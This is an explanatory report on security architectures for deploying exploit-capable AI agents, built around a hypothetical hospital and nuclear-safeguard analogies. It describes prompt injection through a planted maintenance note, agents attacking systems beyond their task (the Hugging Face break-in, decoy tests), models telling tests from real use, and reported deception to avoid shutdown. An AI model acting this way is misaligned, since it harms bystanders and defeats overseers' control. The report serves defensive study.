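# Security architectures for deploying high-risk AI tools, and how far existing security practice transfers

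## What makes an AI tool high-risk, and what can go wrong when it is deployed?

A high-risk AI tool is one that could cause severe harm if someone stole, misused or hijacked it, or if it acted beyond its authority. Models that can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them are the clearest current case. Hospitals, banks and power companies have good reason to want such a model because it can show them their weak points before a criminal finds them, but criminals want it for the same ability. A developer that wants to serve these organizations without helping criminals needs a deployment architecture, which is the arrangement of hardware, software, people and rules it uses to make a model available and keep it within limits.

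### From a trained model to a deployed system

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the general-purpose models behind these tools as neural networks, which are many layers of small processing units with connections between them. During training, an algorithm runs huge numbers of examples through the network and adjusts the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. These strengths, called weights, are numbers stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Running a trained model is called inference, and it happens each time someone asks a chatbot a question.

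Customers usually use an AI model as part of a larger system. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between the two. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. If the developer connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, the result is an agent, which can take actions as well as produce text. A user gives the agent a goal in ordinary language, and it works through the steps with little supervision. This matters for security because an agent can run a harmful command itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only if a person follows it.

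Deployment means making the system available for use, either inside the company that built it or to outsiders. Outsiders normally reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests, and the weights stay with the developer. A developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, but then gives up most of its control over what people do with them.

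*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* from the American research institute RAND (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), tracks fifteen families of security control across design, development, deployment and operation. Eleven of them apply at every stage, and only one, monitoring the running system for abnormal behaviour, first appears at deployment. This suggests that much of a deployed model's security depends on earlier work. But deployment brings new exposure, because strangers send requests, outside documents enter the system, and the model's actions affect real machines.

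### High-risk by capability, and high-risk by use

RAND's *Considerations for High-Risk AI Systems*, a chapter of the same guide, defines high-risk systems by what the model can do and by how people use it. A model that can write attacks on software is high-risk whatever its customers intend, and a much weaker program also qualifies if it has a sensitive role, such as setting drug doses.

Past accidents give reason to judge an AI tool's risk by how it is used. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability, and that many recorded harms involved single-purpose systems. It argues that policies based on broad capability overlook the careless design and deployment of less powerful systems. This seems right about the past, but incident records cannot include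 harms from abilities that models have only just acquired, so they are a poor reason to stop using capability as a test of risk.

European law uses "high-risk" more narrowly. A system's intended purpose is a decisive factor in whether the EU's AI Act classifies it as high-risk, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. A buyer can therefore learn little from the legal label about what other people could use a model to do.

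Risk depends on a system's architecture as well as its capability and use. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* points out that two systems with similar capabilities can attract different attacks and fail in different ways, depending on how their owners built and connected them. A model that can describe a software flaw in a chat window poses different risks when it has a command line and a route into a company's network, though no capability test would show the difference.

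### One capability line: OpenAI's Critical threshold

Some developers set capability lines in advance and tie stronger safeguards to them. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, a company policy that dates from December 2023. Its Critical threshold for cybersecurity turns on exploits, which are working methods of attack on a software flaw, and in particular on zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the threshold if either of these is true:

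- It can find such flaws and build working exploits for them, at all severity levels, in many hardened critical systems in real use, with no human intervention. (A hardened system is one whose owners have deliberately strengthened it against attack.)
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for an attack on a hardened target and carry it out from beginning to end.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, would reach the Critical level. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level, High. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from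 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

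The threshold is imprecise because the definition contains no numbers and OpenAI decides what counts as "many". OpenAI also ran the evaluations and made the designation. The expert-led examples it gave cover a browser and an operating system, which is less than the definition seems to require. However, the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release because of these findings. The designation therefore deserves more trust than a developer's claim that its model is harmless. Developers have some motive to advertise a powerful model, but delaying it is an expensive way to do so.

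OpenAI still planned to release the model generally, but with limits on the most advanced cybersecurity work. A small group of testers would get access for that work first, and other defenders later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

### Four routes to harm, in one hospital

Suppose a hospital's security team gets access to a model of this kind. The hospital runs patient-record software that a supplier last rewrote ten years ago, and infusion pumps that staff are afraid to update. Five analysts use the model as an agent that can read source code, scan parts of the network and run commands. The team asks it to find flaws and prove each one with a working exploit, because a list of possible flaws would be too long to act on. An attacker would want the same abilities, and the same flaws and exploits.

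Attackers can steal a model's weights without going through the hospital. A criminal group, a foreign intelligence service or a disloyal employee of the developer might target the machines that store them. A separate RAND study of this problem describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. A thief gets those capabilities without paying for the training, which for a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Someone could then use the stolen copy to attack the hospital's record system, and the developer could not refuse the requests, read the logs or switch the copy off. If the hospital insists on running the model in its own building, perhaps to keep patient data there, its server room also becomes a target for weight theft.

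An analyst who misuses the tool already has authorized access. He can request a working exploit against the hospital's infusion pumps, which is a normal part of his job, and then sell it to someone who plans to use it on the same pumps elsewhere. A criminal with an analyst's password could do the same. In both cases, the attack targets the rules about who may request what. Verifying identity helps only partly, because it shows who is asking but not what he will do with the answer. RAND lists shared credentials and missing audit trails among the common failures in this part of a system. If all five analysts use one login, the hospital may never find out which of them took the exploit.

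A hijacker has no account, and instead plants instructions in documents or data that the agent will read, an attack called prompt injection. At the hospital, this could be a supplier's maintenance note containing an instruction to send the network plan to an outside address. The agent could comply because it has the analyst's permissions. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer who writes as ekr (2026), holds that nobody yet knows how to secure agents completely, and he treats any third-party input as potentially malicious. That standard is awkward for a hospital, because the tool is mostly used to read other people's code and documents.

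Harm can occur without an adversary. An analyst asks the agent to confirm a flaw on a test copy of the record system. The test copy is down, so the agent tries the exploit on the live system, and the wards lose their records for an afternoon. The boundary around the agent's tools fails because it lets the agent reach a machine outside its task. Something similar happened in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, told to develop exploits and running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never did, which is encouraging. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real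 use, so a clean score in a simulation is weaker evidence of safe behavior in deployment than it seems.

The routes can be hard to distinguish in a log file. Suppose the hospital's agent starts scanning a nearby clinic's network. An analyst may have told it to, it may have followed a planted instruction, or it may have strayed there while pursuing a legitimate goal. The network traffic would look the same in each case. To tell them apart, the hospital needs a record of what the analyst asked, what the agent read and which steps it took in between. Even that record may not be enough, since ekr notes that a model can also behave maliciously because an untrusted party trained it. In that case, the tampering happened before the hospital signed the contract.

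Not all developers categorise the risks this way. OpenAI names two pathways to severe cyber harm: malicious actors using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. It addresses theft separately, through the stronger protection and encryption of model weights it announced in August. It has no separate category for hijacking, which has features of both pathways, since someone intends harm but the user is honest, so checks on the user will not catch it.

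### The classic design principles

Computer security had rules for limiting what programs and people can do long before high-risk AI tools existed. The standard source is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial paper that set out eight design principles. Five ideas from that tradition matter most for deploying these tools, though not all of them appear in the paper under their current names.

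Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. The hospital's agent needs the source code and a connection to the test copy, but not everything the analyst's own account can open. With tight permissions, a hijacked agent can do little more than one working as intended. The rule is still in daily use, and RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* uses it for staff access to sensitive data at the design stage. Applying it to an agent is harder because someone has to know in advance what access the task will require, and nobody can predict the course of a search for unknown flaws.

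Separation of duties requires two parties for a dangerous step. The 1975 paper describes a closely related principle, separation of privilege, which the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* illustrate with a missile that launches only if two people agree. At the hospital, one analyst could request an exploit, and a colleague could approve any use of it outside the test copy. A second instance of the same model would be an unreliable approver, because text that misleads one instance will probably mislead the other.

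With fail-safe defaults, a system refuses whatever its owner has not expressly allowed. The hospital lists the addresses the agent may contact, and the system blocks every other address, including ones nobody thought of. By extension, the agent stops if its monitoring fails. The hospital has to be careful with this, because an agent that stops halfway through a repair may leave the record system worse off than before.

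Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that the failure of one does not cause harm. It is not among the eight principles, but OpenAI uses it against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, running separate classifiers to look for abuse, and searching for abusers afterwards. These safeguards help to the extent that they fail for different reasons.

The trusted computing base is a later term for the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. The advice to keep it small comes from the first item on the 1975 list, economy of mechanism, which is the principle that a design should be as simple and small as possible so that people can test it. A few hundred lines of code that block network connections can meet that standard, but a neural network cannot, because its weights were not written by hand and no one can check them line by line. A cautious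 design therefore leaves the model outside the trusted base and sets limits that hold even when the model misbehaves. This also excludes the model's trained refusals, which are part of the model, and most of the classifiers that monitor it, which are models too.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder defined confinement as giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. The hospital faces this problem when a rented agent reads its network plan, except that the agent can also look for flaws in whatever confines it.

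In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard in the security profession, while simplicity and complete mediation (checking every access to every object) had not thrived. A hospital trying to confine an agent that can find software flaws would depend heavily on simplicity and complete mediation.

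## What do the proposed security architectures contain?

Because nobody can check a model's weights line by line, the hospital has to place its controls around the model. Three current sets of guidance describe how to do this. The RAND guide covers all types of AI systems. Google's *Controls*, part of its Secure AI Framework, lists the risks each control addresses and who can implement it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) focuses on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, wrote it with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

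Most of the technical controls in the three proposals belong to one of seven parts: identity and access, a request gateway, a protected environment where the model runs, a broker that checks the model's tool calls, output handling, logging, and a means of stopping the system. None of the proposals sets out a single blueprint.

### The seven parts

Identity and access controls establish who or what is making a request and what that person or program may do. They address misuse by outsiders and theft of the weights by staff who don't need access to them. RAND recommends a unique access token for each application, with the minimum necessary privileges. The Australian Signals Directorate wants each agent to have its own cryptographic keys so that it does not use its user's login. A registry lists the valid agents, and the system refuses any agent or key not in it.

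The agencies illustrate the danger with an invented company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the agent's name. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a program with many permissions to act for them. A separate identity makes such an attack easier to trace, but does little to prevent it unless the agent's permissions are also narrow.

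Users' requests reach the model through the gateway, which checks credentials, limits how many requests one source can send and filters harmful input, mostly to prevent misuse. A developer can also run a safety classifier there to detect signs of misuse. Web services have used gateways for years, but they are less effective for agents because much of what an agent reads doesn't pass through the gateway. An agent fetches documents after the gateway has approved the request, and those documents can contain prompt injections. The agencies therefore recommend checks wherever information enters or leaves the system, including at each tool call.

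The protected inference environment sits behind the gateway and consists of the machines that hold the weights and run the model. Its main purpose is to prevent theft. RAND recommends a software interface that lets other programs use the weights without copying them. It also recommends confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while the processor is working on them. RAND's separate study of weight theft identified 38 distinct attack vectors, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The environment also has to confine a model that acts beyond its authority, and defenses against theft will not necessarily stop a capable model from getting out.

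A model cannot open a file or scan a network by itself. It writes a request to use a tool, and other software carries the request out. The broker, which sits between the model and that software, checks the tool, the target and the agent's credential, then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. The proposals name the broker differently. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a central "policy decision point" for each request, while Google mentions reference monitors, an older term for components that check every access. Every call has to be checked because permissions can become outdated. In another of the agencies' invented cases, a customer-support agent relies on permissions it received at start-up, and an attacker uses them to reach account functions that should have required a fresh check.

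The broker is probably the most useful part against hijacking and unauthorised action. It works even if the model fails to detect a malicious instruction, and it can be ordinary code with a short list of rules that people can test. But it can enforce only what those rules express. It is easy to write a rule that blocks connections to the live record system, but much harder to write one that judges whether a particular command on the test copy is sensible. The agencies also suggest a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. This agent could make subtler judgements, but using it requires trusting another model.

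Output handling means treating the model's output as untrusted input for the next program or person. RAND recommends that system owners specify an output format and validate the output with deterministic code, which always produces the same result for the same text. This helps if a hijacked model's report contains a hidden command and another program will process the report. Similar checks can catch patient data before it leaves the system. Output handling does little against a dishonest analyst, because the analyst has permission to request exploits.

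Logging helps with all four routes to harm, mainly by letting people detect and reconstruct what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to record prompts, tool calls, and the agent's use of memory, reasoning and actions, and to keep agents in enclaves where they cannot write to the logs. RAND recommends tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later change. Agents produce long chains of reasoning and a lot of repetitive data, and the agencies warn that people may struggle to find anything meaningful in the logs.

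Stopping the system takes more than switching off the model, because the agent may hold valid credentials and have jobs running on other machines. The agencies recommend interrupting agents while they run, automatically cutting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and rolling back to a version known to work. None of these measures can recall a stolen copy of the weights or an exploit that has already left the organisation's systems. Some smaller actions are also irreversible. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system, including removing another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Preventing this required a check before the action, because a stop button would have come too late.

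### One request at the hospital

Suppose an analyst asks the agent to check whether the record system's document-upload function has a flaw, and to demonstrate any flaw on the test copy. The hospital rents the model from its developer and runs the agent's tools on its own machines.

The identity system checks whether she may make this request. She logs in with her own account, the hospital confirms that she belongs to the security team, and the developer confirms that the hospital is approved for advanced cybersecurity work. The agent then gets its own credential, which covers the source code and the test copy and expires when the job ends.

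The gateway checks whether the request fits that approval. The safety classifier detects a request for an exploit and would block it for most customers. But the hospital's approval permits such work on its own systems, so the gateway lets the request through. The gateway cannot verify from the text alone that the software belongs to the hospital.

The inference environment controls what the serving software may do with the weights. It allows a call to generate text but would block a call to copy the file. For an honest request, this check is simple and the analyst never notices it.

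The broker lets the agent read the source code and then a supplier's maintenance note that describes the upload function. The note contains a planted instruction to send the network plan to an outside address. The model follows the instruction and requests a connection, which the broker blocks because the address is not on the hospital's list. The agent then returns to its task, finds that the test copy is down, and requests permission to try the exploit on the live record system. The broker blocks this request too, because the agent's credential does not cover that machine. A hijacking caused the first request and misplaced persistence caused the second, but the broker can block both without distinguishing between these causes.

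Two refusals in one job pause the agent and suspend its credential under the hospital's rules. The analyst reads the log, which the hospital keeps on a machine the agent cannot alter, and finds the note. She removes it and starts a new session, because the model in the old one is still working from text that contains the planted instruction. Once the test copy is running again, the agent asks to try the exploit there, and a colleague approves the request. The hospital decided in advance that this step needs human approval, in line with the agencies' advice that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is needed.

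Once the exploit works, output handling controls what may leave the system and where it may go. A scan finds two patients' names in an error message and removes them. The report goes to the team, and the exploit to a restricted store that records every download.

If this analyst had planned to sell the exploit, every decision would have been the same. The hospital would have a record of who downloaded it, which might deter her, but an architecture that permits exploit development for defence also permits it for a trusted person who lies about their purpose.

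### How the list grew

Most of these parts appeared in earlier proposals. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed a few security controls for models with dangerous capabilities. Security testers would attack the whole infrastructure, other AI systems would help monitor the model, and developers would isolate it and control its access to networks and tools. The list also included a rapid way to disable the model's actions and its connections to other systems. Two parties would have to authorise any change to the infrastructure, and formal verification, a kind of mathematical proof, would show that nobody had tampered with the running model. The paper offered these as examples of practices that the field still had to develop.

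The US NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with six partner agencies, was more practical and more conventional. It advised organisations to encrypt the weights, keep them in an isolated store and require two people for access. It also advised running the model in a hardened container or virtual machine, which separates it from other software on the same computer. In a major incident, operators should be able to disconnect all inbound connections. That would cut users off from a server that answers questions, but an agent that already has its instructions could carry on because its tool calls use outbound connections.

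All of the seven agencies except the FBI later worked on the 2026 guidance for agents. That guidance covers the broker and human approval in much more detail, which suggests the agencies had come to see the model's own actions as a larger part of the problem.

| Part | RAND | Google | Australian Signals Directorate | NSA | Shevlane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and access | Unique token for each application | Authorised users and endpoints only | Cryptographic identity for each agent | Multifactor authentication, role-based access | Two-party authorisation of changes |
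| Gateway | Gateways, input filters, rate limits | Filtering of adversarial queries | Input checks, injection filters, rate limits | Authentication and input checks | Not listed |
| Inference environment | Hardened servers, software interface to weights | Minimal internal access to weights | Separate enclaves for agents | Hardened containers, isolated weight storage | Machines with a single tenant, integrity checks |
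| Tool broker | Limits on access to networks, services and APIs | Least privilege, user approval | Decision on each request, approved tools, human approval | Not listed | Tight control of tool access |
| Output handling | Fixed formats, validation by ordinary code | Blocking or cleaning of insecure output | Cross-checks, data loss prevention | Minimal data in responses | Not listed |
| Logging | Tamper-evident logs of inputs and outputs | Actions, tool use and reasoning | Full activity, in logs agents cannot write to | Inputs, outputs, intermediate states, errors | Monitoring of behaviour, audit of changes |
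| Stopping | Traffic blocking, replacement with a weaker model | General incident response | Interruption, permission cuts, rollback | Blocking of users, disconnection, rollback | Disabling of actions and integrations |

The table shows which parts each proposal contains, but some entries are much stronger than others. Google has no separate control for stopping an agent. None of the fifteen risks it lists, such as prompt injection and model exfiltration, covers the dishonest analyst, an authorised customer who uses the model to harm somebody else. Its control that limits access to authorised users addresses denial of service and reverse engineering. RAND recommends monitoring for misuse, but connects this to threats such as broken authentication, excessive agency and model theft.

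Both lists seem to come from a tradition of protecting applications from attackers. A high-risk tool needs this, but people who have never used the tool also need to be protected from it.

### Hosted service, self-hosted model, agent with tools

With a hosted service, the developer keeps the weights and runs the gateway and the inference environment. The hospital is responsible for its own accounts, the data it sends and what it does with the answers. NSA excludes this case from its 2024 guidance, which is for organisations that deploy and operate AI systems themselves. The hospital's greatest new risk is probably exposure of its data, since source code and network plans go to another company's servers. RAND's controls include encryption in transit and software that removes sensitive information before the model processes it, but a model cannot analyse a network whose details the hospital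 has deleted.

A hospital that hosts its own model takes on the developer's security duties. Google makes the model's creators responsible for controlling access to weights, and customers only if they store models. A hospital that stores a model needs the isolated vault and two-person access that NSA recommends. It should also inspect an imported model in a separate secure zone before allowing it onto the main network. RAND adds physical security for computers on the owner's premises: badge and biometric checks, guards, cameras, 90 days of access records, and controlled destruction of old hardware. Few hospital server rooms are likely to meet that standard.

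The developer also loses most of its control over misuse. It no longer sees the requests, and anyone who controls the hospital's server may be able to remove the filters. RAND's option of replacing a deployed model with a weaker one works only if whoever has the copy cooperates. ekr considers local models somewhat safer, though still vulnerable to malicious training. That may be right for a hospital worried about what an outside provider could do, but for everyone else each extra copy is another target for thieves. A developer therefore has good reason to refuse self-hosting for a model at OpenAI's Critical level.

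A model with tools needs a broker in both arrangements. Most of the work of securing tool use falls to the customer. Google makes "model consumers" alone responsible for agent permissions, user approval and agent logging. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides the work similarly, with developers continuing to work on defences against prompt injection and deployers able to use established controls such as sandboxing and least privilege.

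This arrangement makes sense because only the hospital knows which machines its agent should reach. However, it also splits the evidence of an incident between the hospital and the developer. When a hosted model drives local tools, the developer can see the text that enters and leaves the model, while the hospital can see what the commands did to its machines. Reconstructing the whole event requires both sets of logs, so the contract should specify how quickly each party must hand over its own.

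### Whether the model counts as a possible adversary

The proposals differ most on whether they treat the model itself as a source of threat. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues named three sources: insiders, outsiders and "the model itself as a vector of harm". The last category covers models that might evade monitoring or exploit the systems they run on. In its guidance a year later, NSA warned that models may contain malicious code, but it treated the adversary throughout as a person who steals, tampers with or misuses the system.

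RAND recommends restricting a language model's access to networks and internal services "to mitigate insider threats", which could refer to a disloyal employee or to the model. The threats it lists beside this control include excessive agency and insecure plugins, which describe a program with too much access, whether or not it tries to escape control. Google names "rogue actions" as a risk and assigns four controls specifically to it: output validation, user approval, limited permissions and logging. All four would help against a model that resists control, but none involves testing whether the model can get around them.

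The Australian Signals Directorate goes furthest of the three current proposals. It reports that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, including hiding their capabilities, and warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. It recommends that operators regularly test whether an agent can get past its monitors, input filters and human approvers, and that they compare the agent's stated intentions with its actions. However, the guidance is inconsistent. Its section on "rogue agents" is mostly about agents compromised by an outside attacker, and it suggests that agents validate each other's outputs, which is weak protection if they share a fault or cooperate.

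The practical disagreement is about whether an agent's account of its own actions counts as evidence. The hospital can ask a model that is unreliable but not deceptive why it scanned a clinic's network, and will often get a useful answer. But if the model might deceive, the hospital needs a record that the model could not write or edit, and a way to stop the model without its cooperation.

RAND holds that most real-world failures originate in orchestration, the code that connects a model to memory, tools and other steps, rather than in the model. It gives no figures for this, but the claim is plausible and is a reasonable argument for worrying less about deception. A hospital that studies deceptive models while leaving its agent with administrator rights has its priorities wrong. However, the same controls often address both problems. For example, a broker outside the model limits a badly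 configured agent as well as a deceptive one.

The July incident at Hugging Face also suggests that a threat model for a tool that can attack computers should include the tool itself, even if people disagree about whether it has intentions. OpenAI's test had used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). Hugging Face's defenders faced an intrusion whatever the reason for the agents' behaviour.

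### The evidence that these controls work

The proposals give reasons for their controls but almost no measurements of how well those controls work. RAND is the most open about its method. Hodgson and colleagues based RAND's guide on industry practice and expert insight, and RAND subjects such tools to peer review. To rank the controls, RAND used lists of threats from OWASP (a software security project) and BIML (a machine-learning security institute). It calculated a weighted sum of these threats to estimate which controls could reduce risk the most, and it presents the ranking as a starting point.

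Such a sum favors controls that address many threats. In RAND's controls for internal systems, regular monitoring of interactions with the model addresses 19 listed threats. In its controls for external products, the software interface that prevents illegitimate copying of the model weights addresses three. These counts leave out how heavily RAND weighted each threat, but they show that the method captures the range of attacks monitoring addresses and not how often monitoring would catch one. For a developer worried mainly about theft, the interface may matter more.

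Google matches controls to risks but does not report test results alongside them. The NSA aligns its advice with general cybersecurity goals that other American agencies drew from existing frameworks, and MITRE's *SAFE-AI* takes its controls from a general government catalogue. Experience with ordinary computer systems is evidence for these controls, but it supports encrypting a file of model weights much more strongly than filtering prompt injections, because those attacks consist of ordinary language.

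The scenarios in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance illustrate how a control is supposed to help, but they do not show how often it does. The agencies consider reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible" because the results of existing evaluations may differ after minor changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

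The hospital's plan does not meet that condition, because an agent that writes exploits against patient-record software is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive. The most detailed agent architecture therefore comes from agencies that advise against this use. If the hospital goes ahead, their advice on phased deployment still applies. The hospital could start by letting the agent read source code, then give it access to the test copy after the broker and the stop have worked in drills, and give it no access to the live wards.

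## How well do nuclear, biological and chemical safeguards serve as a model?

Governments have spent decades guarding nuclear weapons, plutonium, dangerous microbes and toxic chemicals, and some AI researchers and companies have borrowed from that experience. Safeguards for such weapons and materials usually rely on some property of the thing they guard, such as being scarce, physical, easy to count or rarely used. If an AI model lacks that property, the safeguard can fail, no matter how dangerous the model is.

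### The arguments for and against the comparison

The case for treating some AI tools as destructive capabilities starts from the harm they could do. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI to nuclear technology because of its consequences, but accepts that the two work quite differently. Both can cause irreversible harm, and both have peaceful and hostile uses. The exploit for the hospital's infusion pumps fits this description because it is as useful to a criminal as to the hospital, and nobody can take it back once it is released.

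If a tool could do such serious harm, there is a case for not leaving its security to the company that profits from it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied American security rules for nuclear power, chemical plants, health care and other industries. The bodies behind those rules believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. The same may be true of AI, since a company racing its competitors can see security as an expense and a delay.

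*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main precedent, partly because it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on limits and checking compliance, and partly because AI researchers already have intuitions about nuclear deterrence. Those intuitions make the comparison a convenient way to explain the stakes, but they don't show that AI and nuclear weapons are alike.

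Critics of the comparison point out that a model has thousands of uses, unlike a warhead, which has one. The model that writes exploits for the hospital also summarises maintenance notes and explains old source code, and a rule that blocks access to the model would prevent these uses too. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb and owned it from the start. AI changes quickly, so negotiators could spend years on an agreement about systems that have since become obsolete.

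The strongest practical objection is that AI models are digital. Makrehchi concedes that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread easily once someone releases the weights. Fujimoto and Benz go further and describe AI advances as coming from small laboratories and computing clusters. That description fits the leading models poorly, because training them takes so many chips. These models, like plutonium, are difficult and expensive to make. But a finished model is easy to copy, so the difficulty of making it no longer protects anyone.

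Mitch and colleagues add that there is little precedent for a private company's lapse in AI security causing serious harm to society. Policy therefore depends heavily on how policymakers imagine the risk. The break-in at Hugging Face has since provided one real case, though on a far smaller scale than a nuclear accident.

### Hatz's review of 43 works

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, examined what researchers have actually learned from the comparison. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, and then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. A work qualified if it was mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear field. She excluded works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or theory, made no explicit recommendations for AI, or argued only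 for extending existing international law to particular AI applications. This left 43 works, which she sorted into four problem areas:

- **Early development of the technology.** These works look at the years around the first atomic bomb. Ord, for example, describes how Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, and he doubts that similar security would keep rival AI teams far behind.
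- **International security and strategy.** Authors ask how rival states might deter one another, and whether they could control advanced chips as they control the uranium and plutonium used in bombs.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Many works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Most of them also stress the agency's trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software.
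- **Domestic safety regulation.** Here the models are nuclear power regulators and their counterparts in fields such as aviation. One proposal would make developers demonstrate that certain risks stay below a limit fixed in advance.

Hatz accepts that the two fields differ greatly, but replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War, and it can make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. It can also provide warnings. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the reviewed works concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead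 could fail for the same reason.

Her argument is convincing for diplomacy and history. It is less helpful to a hospital choosing safeguards, because a failure may teach a useful lesson, but the exploit has still leaked. Her method also somewhat favours her conclusion. She selected works whose authors already thought a nuclear case worth studying, so the review cannot show how often the comparison misleads people. Mitch and colleagues are more cautious. They treat the regimes they studied as sources of good and bad lessons, and decline to call them best practices.

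### The two-person rule

Under the two-person rule, two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile silo, the two launch switches are too far apart for one person to turn both.

The rule works because these occasions are rare and both people know what a correct step looks like. Some operations on an AI model are similar. A developer seldom needs to copy the weights to a new site, switch off a production safeguard or approve a new customer for exploit development. Requiring two people for such steps is practical, and the NSA already recommends it for access to stored weights. The main adaptation needed is to ensure that the two approvers are different people. One person cannot stand in two places in a silo, but on a computer network, someone who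 steals a colleague's login can give both approvals. Each approver therefore needs a separate device or key, and no administrator should be able to change the approval system alone.

The rule fails if it has to cover everything an agent does. If each of the hospital's five analysts gives the agent 20 tasks a day, and each task takes 200 tool calls, the agent makes 20,000 calls a day. If two people each spent 30 seconds on every call, the checks would take about 333 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 40 people. Most of the commands would be harmless, and after a week or two the checkers would probably approve almost anything.

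Now suppose the hospital requires two people to check the agent's work only before it runs an exploit, which happens 20 times a day. At five minutes per check, the pair spends a little over three hours a day in combined time. The hospital can spare that time, but it has to define the dangerous steps in advance. A nuclear force can write a short list of critical steps and leave it unchanged for years, but an agent searching for unknown flaws may find a harmful step that nobody listed, and the broker would then treat it as routine.

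### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. A higher authority holds the code, and the people who have the weapon cannot arm it without that code. Some designs disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, when it kept many weapons in allied countries and worried that someone might seize one or use it without permission.

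Permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, are an attractive model for AI because they separate possession from use. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites them as support for the idea that states can credibly lock certain weapons. It discusses them alongside "active shields", a proposed class of weapons with built-in constraints that would limit or prevent their use in an attack. Such constraints could help a country reassure its rivals that it was not preparing a first strike.

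A permissive action link, the lock on a nuclear weapon, is hard to remove because it is part of a complicated physical object. Model weights have no comparable place for a lock. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can train it again. A related safeguard has already failed in Evo 2, a model that reads and generates DNA sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), other researchers got past this restriction with further training and gave the model a modest version of one missing ability. Developers have also tried "weight-locking" methods, which aim to make such retraining less effective.

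A closer equivalent to a warhead's lock would use hardware to control access to the weights. The developer would encrypt them and release the key only to approved processors running approved software. Someone who stole the encrypted file would be in roughly the same position as someone who stole a locked warhead. This could protect backup copies and weights in transit very well, because nobody needs to run the model while it is being stored or moved.

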